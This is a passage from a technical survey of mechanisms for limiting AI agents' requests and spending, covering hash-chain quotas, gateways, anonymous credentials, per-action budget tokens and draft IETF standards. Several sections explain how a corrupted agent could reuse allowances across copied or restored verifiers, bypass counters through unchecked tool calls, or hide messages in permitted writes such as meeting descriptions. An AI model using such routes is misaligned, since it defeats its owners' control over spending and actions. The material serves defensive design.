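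### Copied and restored verifiers

An honest verifier can also allow more requests than the quota if it doesn't keep a record of what it has accepted. The Provider's permission for each MAGIQ session contains a random number, and the responder has to record the numbers it has seen. Copies of Bob's agent that keep separate records are therefore as open to reuse in MAGIQ as in PayWord. A corrupted initiator could send each copy the same opening message and signed root, and each would allow the full quota. Naming the responder in every hash doesn't prevent this, because the copies share a name. The chain wouldn't reveal the reuse afterwards either, because each copy could show a valid root and no more tokens than Alice had signed for.

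The copies need to share only a list of the sessions they have opened, not a record of every request. A single operation must check whether a session is on the list and add it if not. Bob's network can then send all later messages in a session to the copy that opened it.

Restoring an agent from a backup causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice has signed a chain of 1,000 tokens. Bob's agent makes a backup after 300 requests and crashes after 700. The restored agent expects token 301, so a corrupted initiator could reuse tokens 301 to 700 on new requests and get 400 extra answers. Lamport's remedy of skipping ahead suits people who log in once an hour, but an agent might send hundreds of requests in a minute.

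Bob's agent could instead end every open session after a restart and require new sessions. It would also have to reject old opening messages, since the backup may not include the latest random numbers. In the published protocol, neither Alice's signature on the root nor the Provider's permission contains a date, so the restored agent could not tell an old session from a new one. If the Provider added the time of issue to its signature, Bob's agent could refuse any permission issued before the crash.

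### The software that signs the roots

Alice's signature fixes the quota, but in practice a program signs for her. The agent sends the program a root and gets back a signature. If the program signs every root it receives, a corrupted agent can get a new allowance whenever it asks.

The program cannot refuse a second request outright, because MAGIQ lets an agent continue a session with another chain. It must instead keep a running total for each task. Anyone who can change that total or use the signing key can raise the quota, so MAGIQ's assumption of trusted hardware matters, especially when the program and the agent share one device.

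The program also cannot tell from a root which agent the chain is for, because the responder's name goes into every hash but cannot be read from the 32-byte result. If Alice allowed ten requests to Bob's agent and two to Carol's, her agent could claim that a chain of ten was for Bob's agent and then use it with Carol's. Asking Alice to approve each root herself would not help, since she would see only random-looking characters.

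It is better for the program to make the chain itself after the agent names the responder and the session, because the program then has the details of what it is signing for. Alice still has to trust the program, but it can be small and never has to interpret messages from strangers, so it is much easier to protect than an agent built around a language model.

### Requests of unequal importance

With a quota of four, Alice's agent could check Bob's availability four times or cancel four of his meetings. Even if Bob's agent required three tokens for each cancellation, an agent with 60 tokens could cancel 20 meetings. To prevent cancellations altogether, Bob needs a rule about what other agents may request.

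The number of requests is also a poor measure of cost. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studies attacks that make an agent spend its owner's money by enlarging the text it sends to the model. Its strictest setting allows at most ten tool calls in total, two calls per turn, and three consecutive turns with tool calls. It also flags a prompt that grows by more than 5,000 language-model tokens in one turn, and stops the agent once it has spent more than five cents. The owner still pays for the call that crosses the spending limit.

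*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a counter that acts earlier. Before each call, it reserves an upper estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the estimate exceeds what is left. This works only if the estimate is high enough, which requires the model provider to respect the limit on output length. Both designs use plain counters on the computer that runs the agent. Neither needs a hash chain, because the agent's owner runs the counter and doesn't have to prove the count to anyone.

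### Calls that no verifier checks

MAGIQ counts only messages between registered agents. A search engine or database does not check chain tokens, so an agent can call either as often as the service allows. One request from Alice's agent might lead Bob's agent to make 50 tool calls, and the quota would still fall by one. The agents could also write to each other in a shared document, where no verifier counts the messages.

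The program that runs an agent can count its tool calls. *Concordat* (2026) does this, and also tracks language-model tokens and dollars. When an agent hands work to another, the program moves part of the budget to the new agent, so the two cannot spend the same allowance. This is simpler than MAGIQ's Merkle trees, but it requires one program to control both agents. That program can also contain ordinary bugs. Version 0.0.3 let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent, and it ignored a dollar budget that had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

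A counter of this kind covers only the calls that pass through it. Alice could block her agent's direct access to the network so that every call has to go through the counter. Even then, her agent could hide a message in something it is allowed to write, such as a meeting description.

### A central counter

If all of an agent's traffic has to pass through one server, called a gateway, that server can count all of it. In the workshop example from the previous section, Alice's gateway would start at 60 and subtract one for each request to Bob's, Carol's or Dave's agent. It could also count tool calls. Alice would not have to divide her budget in advance, and her agent could not use the same allowance twice.

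Bob can limit incoming requests at his own gateway, just as Alice limits outgoing ones at hers, so he doesn't have to trust hers. This removes much of the need for a hash chain as long as each owner controls the network around their agent. If Alice's agent runs on another company's computers, she may not have that control, and a signed quota that responders check becomes more useful.

The gateway has to be online for every request. If each trip through the gateway added a tenth of a second, 60 requests would take six seconds longer. MAGIQ's agents contact the Provider once per session, so three sessions would add 0.3 seconds. A gateway on Alice's own network would take less than a tenth of a second per trip. The gateway's operator can see which agents Alice's agent contacts and when, and can read the requests unless the agents encrypt them end to end.

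Schrock (2026) says in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token cannot enforce a shared budget by itself. The single chain of 60 failed for the same reason.

Setting money aside in advance, as in NetCard, can reduce contact with the central service. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests payment channels for small payments between agents. In a typical channel, the buyer locks up a sum on a ledger and pays one seller with signed messages, which the seller can check without consulting the ledger each time. But the buyer still has to decide in advance how much each seller might receive, as with MAGIQ's fixed plan.

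### Anonymous credentials

In MAGIQ, the initiator's opening message includes its owner's certificate, and every token leads back to one signed root. Bob's agent can therefore link all the requests in a session to Alice's agent. MAGIQ does this so that owners can be held responsible for what their agents send. A website that only wants to prevent overuse may have no reason to identify its visitors.

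Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how a website could limit agents without identifying their users. It starts with Privacy Pass, an existing protocol that works as follows:

1. Alice logs in to the AI platform that runs her agent. The platform allows her a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
2. Her software picks a random 32-byte number and disguises it.
3. An issuer signs the disguised number without learning the original.
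4. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. Her agent sends the number and signature to a website. The website checks the signature and makes sure that it has not seen the number before.

The AI platform sets the quota by limiting the supply of tokens, and each website keeps a list of used token numbers. The issuer, the platform and the website can't tell which user received a particular token. But two websites that keep separate lists would both accept the same token. If they later compared lists, they could tell that one user had visited both, so an honest user has a reason not to reuse a token.

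Each token takes about half a kilobyte of communication to issue, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A website also cannot cancel the remaining tokens of a user who misbehaves, because it cannot identify them.

Cloudflare describes two newer schemes that need less communication. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the user has a credential that contains a counter. At each request, the website checks that the counter is above zero and issues a new credential with the counter lowered by one. A cryptographic proof hides the counter's value, which the website could otherwise use to recognise a returning user. The agent has to wait for the new credential before sending another request.

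Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) allow parallel requests. The user gets one credential and can present it up to N times at each website, and the websites cannot link her visits. This suits a website that wants to limit its own traffic, but it does not give Alice one budget for all websites. If N is 60, her agent could send 60 requests to each of three websites, or 180 in total.

ACT and ARC also require the issuer and the website to hold the same secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on websites that use Cloudflare. The company says the schemes could be changed so that anyone could verify a credential, but they would be less efficient. When Cloudflare published its account in October 2025, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group was still considering whether to adopt the two schemes.

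### Tokens for a single action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) limits the possible cost of an agent's actions. The agent has no passwords for the database or payment service and can only propose actions. A separate program sorts them into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders.

Reading, adding data and small payments go ahead without a charge to the budget. Suppose the agent proposes a large refund:

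1. The program estimates how much more the refund could cost than a safe alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve. It adds a margin for error.
2. If the result fits the remaining budget, the program reserves that amount and issues a token for this refund alone. The token states a maximum cost and an expiry time. If the amount doesn't fit, the program uses the safe alternative or asks a person.
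3. The payment software checks the token before it sends the money. If the relevant records have changed since the estimate, it rejects the token, and the program must make a new estimate or use the safe alternative.

All agents that share a budget use one ledger. The program checks and reserves each amount in a single step, so two agents cannot spend the same money. It also treats five small refunds as one large one if they are effectively the same transaction, so an agent cannot get around a per-action limit by splitting a refund.

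This handles unequal requests far better than a count, but it depends on the loss estimates. Chen proves that total losses will probably stay within the reserved amounts, provided each estimate has a stated probability of being high enough, but leaves a full test of that assumption to later work. The right budget also varies between tasks. Across four test environments, the reserve needed to release half of the agents' proposed authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units. The system gives no protection if an attacker steals the service's passwords, takes over the software that carries out the actions or uses a hidden channel.

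### Draft internet standards

Several people have submitted individual drafts on agent authorisation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted them as standards.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a signed token that lists the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them. For example, a token might let an agent read files only in one folder. The agent can make a narrower token for another agent without contacting the original issuer, and a service can verify the whole series of tokens offline.

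The token does not limit how often the agent may use a tool, because the agent can sign a new statement for each call. Each statement is short and gives the tool, the inputs and the time. A service that checks only the time may accept the same statement again for about a minute. For actions that cannot be undone, the draft requires services to keep a record of used statements. If several services might receive the same statement, they need to share that record, as copies of a chain verifier do.

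These tokens could work well with a hash chain. Alice could sign the chain's root, the number four, and a rule that her agent may read Bob's free times and propose meetings. Bob's agent would then check the number of requests and whether the rule allows each one. Anyone who obtained the token could read the rule, because Niyikiza's tokens are signed but not encrypted.

Raut's transaction tokens record who started a task and which agent is now acting. Each time another agent takes over, a central service replaces the token and adds one to its "hop count". If an agent makes 20 calls with one token, the hop count stays the same, so a service could not use it as a quota. Another draft, by Kumar (2026), covers permission for agents but explicitly excludes payments and budget ledgers.

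### Comparing the designs

A gateway or shared ledger prevents an agent from reusing one allowance with several verifiers, but it must be online for each action it counts. MAGIQ's fixed plan prevents this reuse without a central check on each request. The other designs in the table either allow the reuse or do not set a quota.

| Design | Who keeps the count | When agents need a central service | Can an agent reuse its allowance with another verifier? | What the verifier learns about the user |
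|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIQ's fixed plan | Each responder | At the start of each session | No | Identity and signed quota |
| Gateway | The gateway | For every request | No, if all traffic passes through it | Whatever the request reveals |
| Privacy Pass | The AI platform, when it allows tokens | To get new tokens | Yes, unless websites share their lists | No identity |
| ARC | Each website, up to a limit set at issue | To get a new credential | Yes, the full limit applies at each website | No identity |
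| Chen's action tokens | A shared ledger | For every proposed action | No | Details of the action |
| Niyikiza's tokens | Nobody | To get the first token | No quota to reuse | Permitted tools and inputs |
| Raut's tokens | Nobody | When a task starts or passes to another agent | No quota to reuse | Identities of the user and agents |
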